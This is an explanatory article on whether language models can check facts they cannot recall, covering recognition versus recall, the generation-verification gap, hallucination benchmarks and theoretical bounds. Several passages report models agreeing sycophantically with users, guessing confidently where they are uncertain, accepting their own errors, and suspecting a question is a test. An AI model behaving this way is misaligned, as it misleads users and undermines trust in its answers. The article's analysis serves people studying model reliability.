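# Checking factual claims when the checker must already know the answer

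## Recalling a fact, recognising it and looking it up

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, so anyone who uses one to check facts must decide which answers to trust. A model can handle a question such as "Which city is the capital of Kazakhstan?" in three ways. It can recall an answer from its training, judge a proposed answer such as "Astana" or "Almaty", or search for documents and take the answer from them.

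*Recall* is producing a fact, and *recognition* is correctly judging whether a proposed answer, called the *candidate answer*, is right. A *closed-book question* is one the model must answer without documents or search. The *checker* judges the candidate answer, and can be the same model, another model, a person or a system with search.

The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana. Almaty, the country's largest city and its capital until 1997, is a troublesome wrong answer because it is plausible and a model may give it in the same tone as the right one. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions, and argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

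A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. The rules require every row, column and three-by-three box to contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Anyone can check these 27 groups for mistakes, even someone who could never have solved the puzzle. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this kind of asymmetry computational. They connect it with P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

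The sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" is grammatical and does not contradict itself, so a checker cannot tell from the wording alone whether it is true. A checker can reject "The capital of Kazakhstan is 1997" on form alone, and a biography that puts the death before the birth because it contradicts itself, but passing these tests only shows that an answer is possible. To establish that it is true, the checker must remember the fact, remember other facts that bear on it, or consult a document. For example, somebody who has forgotten Kazakhstan's capital can still reject "Tashkent" by remembering that Tashkent is the capital of Uzbekistan.

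Everyday memory suggests that judging is easier than producing even for isolated facts. Many people who could not name Kazakhstan's capital would pick Astana from a list. Psychologists have long studied this difference between recall and recognition, and Davidson and colleagues point to dual-process theories, on which the two rely on related but partly distinct mechanisms. They add two reasons to expect a difference in language models. First, a model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a large vocabulary, so a long name gives it several chances to go wrong, while a verdict needs only a choice between "true" and "false". Second, it is generally easier to learn a boundary between right and wrong cases than to learn the whole distribution of cases. None of these arguments establishes how large the difference is. The first reason also has a weakness, because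 a choice between two options is easier to get right by luck.

### Why 80% can mean two different things

Suppose a model scores 80% on open questions and also 80% on yes/no questions about the same facts, where half of the proposed answers are correct. Guessing scores almost nothing on the open questions, so the model can recall roughly 80% of the facts. On the yes/no questions, random guessing scores 50%. If the model has learned a share *k* of the facts and guesses at random on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which is 80% when *k* is only 60%. Random guessing is a simplification because real models also have partial knowledge, but a yes/no score always needs a correction for guessing before it can be compared with a recall score.

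The discount grows when right and wrong candidates are not equally common. If only one candidate in ten is wrong, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict.

A simpler remedy, which they also use, is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right candidates that the checker accepts and the share of wrong candidates that it rejects. The checker that accepts everything gets 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, the same as flipping a coin. This matters particularly for language models because they tend to agree with whatever the user proposes, which is called sycophancy, and a sycophantic model scores very well on a test made up only of true statements.

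Many checkers give a degree of suspicion instead of a verdict. They are usually measured by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the checker ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, two errors and three correct answers make six pairs of an error and a correct answer. A checker that ranks the error as more suspect in five of the six has an AUROC of about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are or on the level of suspicion at which an answer is rejected, so whoever uses the checker still has to choose that level separately.

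### Whose answers the checker judges

All of these measures depend on where the candidate answers come from. Davidson and colleagues separate two situations. In the first, a user proposes an answer and the model judges it, as when somebody types "Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan, right?" In the second, the model judges answers it produced itself. The two are easy to confuse, but a good result in the first is weak evidence of how a model will do in the second.

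Whoever supplies the candidate answers controls how hard they are to judge. The same paper notes that "banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model's own wrong answers, by contrast, are the ones that its stored knowledge made likely. If a model answers "Almaty" because training left it with a stronger link from Kazakhstan to Almaty than to Astana, the same link will tend to favour "yes" when the model considers whether Almaty is right. An experimenter who drew wrong candidates from a list of Asian capitals would mostly be testing the model on cities like Tashkent and Bishkek. The model could reject those easily, earn a high score, and still accept Almaty, the error it actually makes.

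The share of correct answers also changes. Experimenters set it, often at half, when they supply the candidate answers, but it equals the model's accuracy when the model checks its own answers. A model that is right 80% of the time can therefore accept everything it produces and be 80% accurate as a checker without removing any errors.

This is why self-checking needs more than a second opinion from the same source. Discarding some of a model's answers makes the rest more accurate only if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A random filter discards both at the same rate, so it doesn't improve accuracy. The gain in accuracy from filtering is the *generation-verification gap*, though Davidson and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for models being better at judging facts than at producing them.

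A checker can make that gain in three ways. It can detect uncertainty, as when the model is asked the same question several times and gives "Astana" on some tries and "Almaty" on others. It can use stored knowledge that recall missed. For example, the direct question may produce "Almaty", while "Is Almaty the capital?" produces the fact that the government moved in 1997. It can also search for new information. If the model never learned the fact, the first two methods can at most warn that the answer is shaky, and finding the right answer takes a search.

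People who supervise models face the same difficulty. A supervisor who does not know Kazakhstan's capital, and has no time to look it up, sees two equally fluent sentences. If the supervisor approves the more convincing one, they may reward the error, and if those approvals are used in training, the model learns the error.

### How often leading models are wrong

The size of the remaining problem depends on how testers treat "I don't know". The company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the current version, v1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly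 answers the remaining 9% or so.

That is fast progress. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong almost as often as right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of questions correctly on that first version and had a net score of 13, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, so it answered about 41% wrongly. The current version is also harder, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

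Artificial Analysis also publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* get right. The figures above put Fable 5.2's rate at more than half, so when it lacks the answer, it still states a wrong one more often than not. The lowest rate, 4%, belongs to two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, which almost always decline or hedge when they would otherwise be wrong. But their net scores are below Fable 5.2's, which implies that they fail to give a correct answer to at least a third of the questions. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate can go with knowing little.

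The same trade-off appears between successive models from one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on the public part of AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

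SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions that Google developed from earlier work by OpenAI, is closer to a pure test of recall. About three quarters of the answers are a date, a person, a number or a place. A grader model marks each response by comparing it with a trusted reference answer, so the grader does not have to recall the fact itself.

The research group Epoch AI runs its own version, and its results show how much a model's willingness to guess can distort its score. According to the group's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the plain questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026 the group began telling models that the exercise was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it tested again, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, nor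 are scores from testers who use different instructions.

With that caution, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests, reports 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures probably understate what the best models can now recall.

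Google's FACTS suite tests closed-book questions and questions with search in separate parts, so it can be used to compare recalling facts with looking them up. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, with an average score of 68.8% across all four parts. Its error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the closed-book part and 55% lower with search, so looking facts up improved more than recalling them between those two models.

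For every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2, the current leader, gives 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones. A hypothetical checker that accepted 80% of right answers and rejected 80% of wrong ones would let through 632 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The share of right answers among those given would rise from 87% to 96%, a large gain for a user who must not be misled. But the checker would also suppress 158 right answers, and the net score would drop from 67 to about 61.

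Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the checker does as well on the model's own errors as it might on someone else's. The checker should be able to catch some of those errors. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, and a checker could flag such answers just by detecting the uncertainty. If the model is sure of "Almaty", the checker needs other stored knowledge or a document.

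## When a checker with no extra knowledge can still help

A model that checks its own answers without searching has only what it learned in training, but checking can still raise its accuracy in some cases. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines the generation-verification gap, which makes it possible to work out which cases those are.

### What counts as a gain

A model that answers the same question many times spreads its answers over several possibilities. The checker scores each answer, and a fixed rule turns the score into a weight, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, gives a reweighted model. Song and colleagues define the gap as

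gap = expected accuracy after reweighting − expected accuracy before reweighting.

Filtering is the simplest version. Answers that score at or above some threshold get a weight of 1, and the rest get 0.

Suppose a model names Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan on 60% of tries and Almaty on 40%. If the checker gives Astana a weight of 0.9 and Almaty 0.3, multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.54 and 0.12. Astana's share of the total is then 82%, so the gap on this question is 22 percentage points. If the checker gives both cities the same weight, even one as high as 0.9, Astana's share stays at 60% and the gap is zero.

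More generally, let *a* be the share of right answers, *w*₁ the average weight of the right ones and *w*₀ the average weight of the wrong ones. Accuracy after reweighting is *a·w*₁ / (*a·w*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*w*₀). This is higher than *a* only if *w*₁ is larger than *w*₀ and the model produces both right and wrong answers. If the model answers "Almaty" every time, the checker has nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues state the condition as a positive correlation between weight and correctness among the model's own answers. If it holds on every question, the gap must be positive. They add that a checker that tends to score wrong answers higher is still useful to someone with a small set of answers already marked right or wrong, because they can use that set to find out that the scores need reversing.

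Reweighting answers by a checker's scores helps only if the checker scores right answers higher, on average, than wrong answers to the *same* question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, and its checker gives every answer to the first a high score and every answer to the second a low one. Pooled over both questions, right answers score higher on average, and the checker's AUROC looks good. But reweighting changes nothing, because all the answers to each question have the same score, so the checker can't pick out the better ones. The checker is still useful for abstention, because if the model declines the second question, 90% of the answers it gives will be right instead of 50%.

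### A birthday known only to the season

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

If a model knows only that a date falls in autumn, it is equally likely to guess any of the season's 91 days, so it would name the right date once in 91 tries, or about 1.1% of the time.

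Now somebody shows the model a date and asks whether it is right. Half the time the date is the true one, and otherwise it is a random wrong one. The model accepts any date in autumn and rejects all others, so it always accepts the true date. Of the 364 wrong dates, 274 fall outside autumn, so it rejects 75% of those. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 75%, about 88%.

A model that scores 1.1% at recall and 88% at recognition can gain nothing from checking its own answers. It judges random dates well because it knows the right date is in autumn, but it already used that knowledge to choose its answers. Every date it proposes is in autumn, so it accepts them all. Out of 1,000 answers, about 11 are right and 989 wrong both before and after filtering, so the gap is zero.

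The table compares this model with three others.

| What the model knows | How often it names the right date | Balanced accuracy against random wrong dates | Effect of filtering its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 50% | None, because all dates look alike to it |
| The season | 1.1% | 88% | None, because it accepts all its own dates |
| The date | 100% | 100% | None, because it makes no errors |
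| The season, but recall fails to use it | 0.3% | 88% | Accuracy rises from 0.3% to 1.1% |

Only the last model benefits from checking. When asked for the date, it guesses from the whole year, but when shown a date, it can use stored information about the season. Rejecting dates outside autumn removes three quarters of its guesses and makes the remaining ones four times as likely to be right. The checker relies only on information that the model already stored but did not use when producing the date. If DeepSeek-V3 had the season stored at all, such a check would have rejected all three of its answers.

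A checker can also help when the model already uses everything it knows to recall an answer, provided that the model favours some answers over others. Suppose a model has narrowed each of many people's birthdays down to two dates, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first date is right 60% of the time. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If a checker keeps only the likelier date, accuracy rises to 60%, because the model's less likely answer is never given. A model that always gives its likeliest answer is already right 60% of the time, so the checker adds nothing. The autumn model can't gain this way either, because its 91 dates are equally likely.

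The size of the gap depends on how a study defines it. Davidson and colleagues also define a gap for a model checking its own answers, as the share of its verdicts that are right minus the share of its answers that are right. The autumn model, which accepts everything, scores 1.1% on both, so this gap is zero too. But if it rejected all its own dates, 98.9% of its verdicts would be right and the gap would be almost 98 points, even though its answers would be no more accurate. Under Song and colleagues' definition, rejecting everything can't count as a gain, because no answers are left to measure.

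Real models reject some of their own errors, but they are more likely to accept their own than another model's. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical questions about images, using five datasets. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, with no indication of which model had produced them. A statistical model accounted for differences in how lenient each checker was overall and how convincing each model's errors were to all checkers. All six checkers still favoured their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% of comparable errors of its own at the low end of this range and 90% at the high end.

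### The Is-It-Valid test

The birthday example was constructed to make a point, so it may not show how recognition and recall are related in general. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove one general relation between the two in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The relation applies to *pretrained* models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants.

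The proof turns the model into a classifier for an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. The ingredients are:

- *V*, the set of valid statements, and *E*, the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- *p*, the probability of each statement in the text that the training data come from. The proof assumes that this text has no errors, so *p* is zero for everything in *E*.
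- *p̂*, the probability that the model gives to each statement. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*.
- The test itself, in which half the statements come from *p* and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*.
- The classifier, which calls a statement valid if *p̂* is above 1/|E| and an error otherwise. Its misclassification rate on the test is err_iiv.
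- δ, the difference between the total probabilities that *p̂* and *p* give to the statements the classifier accepts.

The threshold of 1/|E| is less arbitrary than it looks. The test shows a valid statement with probability *p*/2 and any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), and these are equal when *p* is 1/|E|. The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Both kinds of mistake the classifier can make imply that the model generates errors. When the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

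The classifier rejects a valid statement only when the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the model gives all rejected valid statements together at most |V|/|E|. But in the training text, their total probability is twice what they add to err_iiv. The model and the training text give rejected statements about the same total probability, with a difference of δ, and any part of the model's total that doesn't go to valid statements goes to errors.

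The term |V|/|E| is small for most facts. A person's birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A small δ is a weak form of *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to produce a small δ because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability could predict the training text better by scaling their probabilities down or up.

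### How much the bound says about the birthday

For the autumn model, *V* contains the true date and *E* the 364 others. Each autumn date has a probability of 1/91, which is above 1/364, so the classifier accepts all 91. It wrongly accepts 90 of the 364 errors, and errors make up half the test, so err_iiv is 45/364, or about 12.4%. Both the model and the training text put all their probability on autumn dates, so δ is zero. The bound is then 90/364 − 1/364, so the model must be wrong at least 24.5% of the time.

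It is actually wrong 98.9% of the time. The bound is true but weak here because the proof counts each accepted error at the threshold probability of 1/364, while the model assigns it 1/91, four times as much.

For a model that knows nothing, the bound is almost exact. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects everything and gets half the test wrong. The bound and the actual error rate both round to 99.7%. For a model that knows the date, err_iiv is zero, and the bound correctly allows an error rate of zero. A model that classifies poorly must therefore also generate poorly, but a model with partial knowledge can do well on the test and still almost never produce the right answer.

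Most of the autumn model's success on the test comes from the random wrong dates. If *E* contains only the 90 wrong dates *in autumn*, the threshold becomes 1/90, and the classifier rejects everything and again gets half the test wrong. The bound rises to 1 − 1/90, or 98.9%, which matches the actual error rate to the first decimal. The model is the same in both calculations, but it loses its advantage at recognition when the wrong candidates are ones it might have proposed itself.

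Averaging over thresholds also shows why 88% is so little help. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* considers questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain, and averages the classifier's error over every threshold from 0 to 1. With *C* choices, the model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times that average. For the autumn model, this lower bound is exactly 98.9%. Its classifier does well at thresholds below 1/91, but at all higher thresholds it rejects every date, including the true one. Good recognition needs only one well-chosen threshold, but reliable recall requires the model to put nearly all its probability on the right answer, so that the answer passes at nearly every threshold.

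### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most where classification is certain to fail. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already studied one such case, under the name "arbitrary facts". Its example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, on which day and why. Arithmetic can settle whether 572 is less than 120,523, but no rule can settle whether the sandwich sentence is true, so a model that never saw the fact can only guess.

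To estimate how often that happens, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. It gauges how much of a population a sample has missed. The share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a training set has 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then roughly 20% of further mentions would be about people who are not in the training set. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to birthdays it has never seen, and since almost all possible dates are wrong, it hallucinates about 20% of the time.

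The seen-once facts are used only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. The bound doesn't imply that models get the seen-once facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, including those seen once, and guesses only on the rest. Its error rate is still about equal to the seen-once share, so the bound can't be much higher in general.

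Kalai and colleagues derive a version of this result from the Is-It-Valid bound and extend it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Let sr be the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*, and let |E| now be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

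With a billion training examples about birthdays and a seen-once share of 20%, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving a bound of 19% if δ is zero. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 percentage points, which is too much for the bound to be informative.

The central step of the proof also shows why self-checking fails on these facts. The model's training did not depend on the answers it never saw, so we can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, its error rate on the test will average 50% for those questions. A checker built from the same model therefore does no better than chance on them, whatever threshold or wording it uses.

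Kalai and Vempala's version of these results assumes that the training data are free of errors, that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. A clue such as "autumn" breaks the last assumption, and a model that picks up such patterns may hallucinate less than the bound suggests. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but some true ones are much more common than others, the guarantee weakens as training data grow and eventually disappears. *Innovation* (2026) proves a bound without this weakness. It shows that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data must hallucinate at a comparable rate, and that a model can avoid this completely only by never producing such statements.

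Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice, because it forces the model to put probability on facts it hasn't seen, as *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) points out. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its probabilities differ greatly from those of the training text, so δ is large and the bound sets no minimum error rate. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to abstain.

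The theory seems to hold up within these assumptions. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied the share of novel facts in simulated training sets and found that hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala predicted. But missing facts are not the only cause of errors. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, so the bound doesn't explain why models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. A checker has more scope to help with this kind of error, because the fact was in the training data and some trace of it may survive.

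### Is verification easier than generation?

Researchers often justify self-checking with the slogan that verification is easier than generation. The Is-It-Valid bound supports this in one sense. For a calibrated model with many possible wrong answers, a low error rate at generation guarantees a low error rate at classification, but not the reverse. However, the bound applies to random errors and doesn't cover the errors that a model makes itself. The autumn model gains nothing from checking its own answers, even though it fits the slogan perfectly.

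A model may gain nothing from checking its own answers even in sudoku, where checking takes less computation than solving. Song and colleagues gave 288 four-by-four puzzles to models of different sizes from the Qwen-2 family and had each model check its own solutions. The largest, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), solved only 8.8% of the puzzles at first, and filtering out the solutions it judged wrong added 17 percentage points. For the three smaller models, filtering changed the score by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The rules of sudoku were enough to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the smaller models could not apply them reliably.

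Isolated facts offer no such rules. A checker can still help by settling on the likeliest answer, but any further gain requires stored knowledge that was not recalled at first. Song and colleagues found little sign of this further gain on a set of trivia questions, where the gap stayed below one percentage point.

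## How well models recognise facts they cannot recall

A model that gains nothing from checking its own answers may still judge a user's proposed answers well. Two research groups measured this ability in 2026. One taught models invented facts and then tested commercial models on real facts, and the other tested what models remember from Wikipedia.

### Teaching a model invented facts

Researchers can rarely tell how often a model met a real fact in training. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by using 150 invented facts on subjects such as politics, medicine and religion, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight models on ten sentences stating each fact. The models were a small one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four open-weight families, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.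 The training included no questions.

After every pass through the sentences, the researchers tested recall ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and recognition ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). They asked each recognition question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model could not do well just by agreeing. All eight models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. For part of the training, models recognised facts well above chance while recalling almost none. With more passes, recall caught up in every model except the small Phi-4, where a gap remained at the end. The gap was not visible in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text.

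The false candidates were easy to reject, though. Nobody can say whether an invented drug cures another invented disease, so the researchers offered Hoibalbali as a cure for real diseases such as malaria. A model can reject that from what it knows about malaria. To accept Hoibalbali as a cure for Axzazari, it needs only a weak association between two names it has seen together. Recognition's early lead may therefore partly reflect how easy the test was.

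Next, the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences containing facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition faded more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model may therefore still recognise a fact it can no longer recall.

### When a fact changes

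In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every sentence to give a new answer and trained the models on the new sentences. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But they still accepted both answers when the researchers offered them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real texts often leave this out too. An article that calls Astana the capital of Kazakhstan seldom adds that Almaty no longer is, so a model trained on old and new articles may answer "Astana" and still accept "Almaty" as correct. A "yes" may then mean only that the answer was once true. A user who suspects this can also ask about the rival answer and see whether the model accepts both.

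A real-world test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States. The researchers asked models whether a certain song held a certain rank in a certain week. Some false candidates were random songs from the top ten, and others had held the same rank up to five weeks earlier or later. The models rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often, especially when they were only a week off. Adjusted for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejecting a song from a nearby week were 42% lower for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

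It is less clear that outdated facts caused these errors. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, which fits that explanation. Gemini 3 Flash accepted both about equally often, so it may instead confuse neighbouring dates.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can control what the models learn, so Davidson and colleagues compared facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them.

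| Fact | Number tested per year | How the false version differed |
|---|---|---|
| Closing value of the S&P 500 share index | 100 | Changed by up to 2% |
| Final score of an NBA basketball game | 50 | Changed by 1 to 10 points |
| Winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery | 40 | Two of the five main numbers changed by 1 to 20 |

The results resembled those for the invented facts. Models could neither recall nor recognise facts about the events with the least coverage. With more coverage, they could recognise the facts but often not recall them, and with still more, they could do both. Models reached this last stage for earlier years with share prices than with basketball scores, and did not fully reach it for any year with lottery numbers.

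The table below gives averages over the three kinds of fact. The last column shows recognition corrected for guessing, using the formula from the first section (twice the score minus 100%).

| Model | Recall | True versions accepted | False versions rejected | Recognition (balanced accuracy) | Recognition, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
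| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |

Recognition scores are 18 to 33 percentage points higher than recall scores before the correction, but within 4 points of them for every model afterwards. On average, then, these models recognised about as many facts as they would if they knew the ones they could recall and guessed on the rest. Recognition does have an advantage for some facts, as the basketball example below shows, but this seems to happen only for facts with a moderate amount of coverage.

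Of the five models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro were also better at accepting true versions than at rejecting false ones. This bias increased from the larger to the smaller Gemini models, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one.

Models also gave verdicts when they had little to base them on. GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most recall questions about the less-covered facts, but no model ever declined to judge a proposed answer. In its written reasoning on two lottery questions, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that one set of numbers was right because such questions often come from real records, and that somebody had made up the other set to test it for hallucination.

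### A dispute about a basketball game

For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the final score half the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. All three figures have margins of error of 5 to 7 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If they ask the model for the score, they have a 50% chance of getting the right one. If they ask it to judge each of their scores separately, there are four possible outcomes.

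| The model accepts | If the verdicts are independent | If the model either knows the game or guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | 75.5% |
| Only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Both scores | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Neither score | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | 12.5% |

The middle column contains the paper's figures. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the verdicts on Alice's and Bob's scores are independent. That is doubtful, because the model surely knows some games better than others, and both verdicts are more likely to be wrong for a game it doesn't know.

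The last column assumes that the model knows 68% of the games and judges them perfectly, and that it accepts any score on the other 32% with a probability of 37.5%. It would still accept 80% of true scores (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.375) and 12% of false ones (0.32 × 0.375), but Bob alone would win 7.5% of disputes, about three times as many as before. Alice does much better than Bob under either assumption.

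The same rates may not hold for the model's own answers. If they did, and 50 of 100 answers were right, the model would accept 40 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 50% across all answers to 40/46, or about 87%, among the accepted ones, but the model would also discard 10 right answers.

The acceptance rate for false scores would probably rise, however, because the model's own errors are harder to reject than random changes. If GPT 5.4 were as biased towards its own errors as the models in *Verification Mirage*, it would accept 24% to 54% of its wrong scores instead of 12%, and accuracy after filtering would be between 77% and 60%. This estimate is rough because that study compared a model's own errors with other models' errors, not with random changes. The acceptance rate for true scores may also change, probably upwards, because a model should more readily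 accept a score it has just recalled. Some of the 50 failures may be refusals, which need no filtering.

Models have difficulty rejecting their own errors, which may also explain why Song and colleagues found so little gain on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models had seen these facts so often that they could recall them as reliably as they could recognise them.

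### When two models are wrong together

Alice and Bob might also ask different models, and each could get an answer that supports their side. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than GPT 5.4 overall, but when the two disagreed about a proposed answer and one of them was right, it was GPT 5.4 in about 30% of cases.

Agreement between the two models does not guarantee that they are right either, because they often made the same mistake. Both accepted 17.2% of the false basketball scores, 2.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Both also accepted 3.0% of the false share prices, 3.3 times the expected rate, and 40.2% of the false lottery numbers, 1.4 times the expected rate. They also rejected the same true answers more often than expected by chance.

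Some of these shared errors would occur even if the models had not learned the same false facts. Questions about old games are hard for every model, and any checker could miss a share price that differs from the real one by a tiny fraction. Whatever the cause, a second model's approval is weaker evidence than that model's accuracy suggests.

### Stored facts that models cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models fail to recall facts. A model may never have stored a fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it (a lost key). The researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and tested 13 models on ten questions per fact. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning, meaning that it wrote out intermediate text before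 answering, and eight times without.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether this fact is *encoded* (stored), the model has to continue the article's text after the words "along with bassist". A second version of the test ends with a question instead. A fact counts as encoded if the model, without reasoning, gets at least one of these two tasks right in more than half of its attempts.

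A fact counts as *known* if the model can answer four questions without the article. It must name the bassist in answer to two differently worded questions, and the band Paterson formed in answer to the other two. It must get all four right in more than half of its attempts.

By these definitions, the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, however, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them. The main difference in larger models was that they had encoded more facts. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not known, even with reasoning, rose from 13% to 32%.

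Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task and question, independently of the others. It would then have encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but would know only 66% (0.9⁴).

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller. The scoring also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded when it had to pass only the two questions in the article's own direction.

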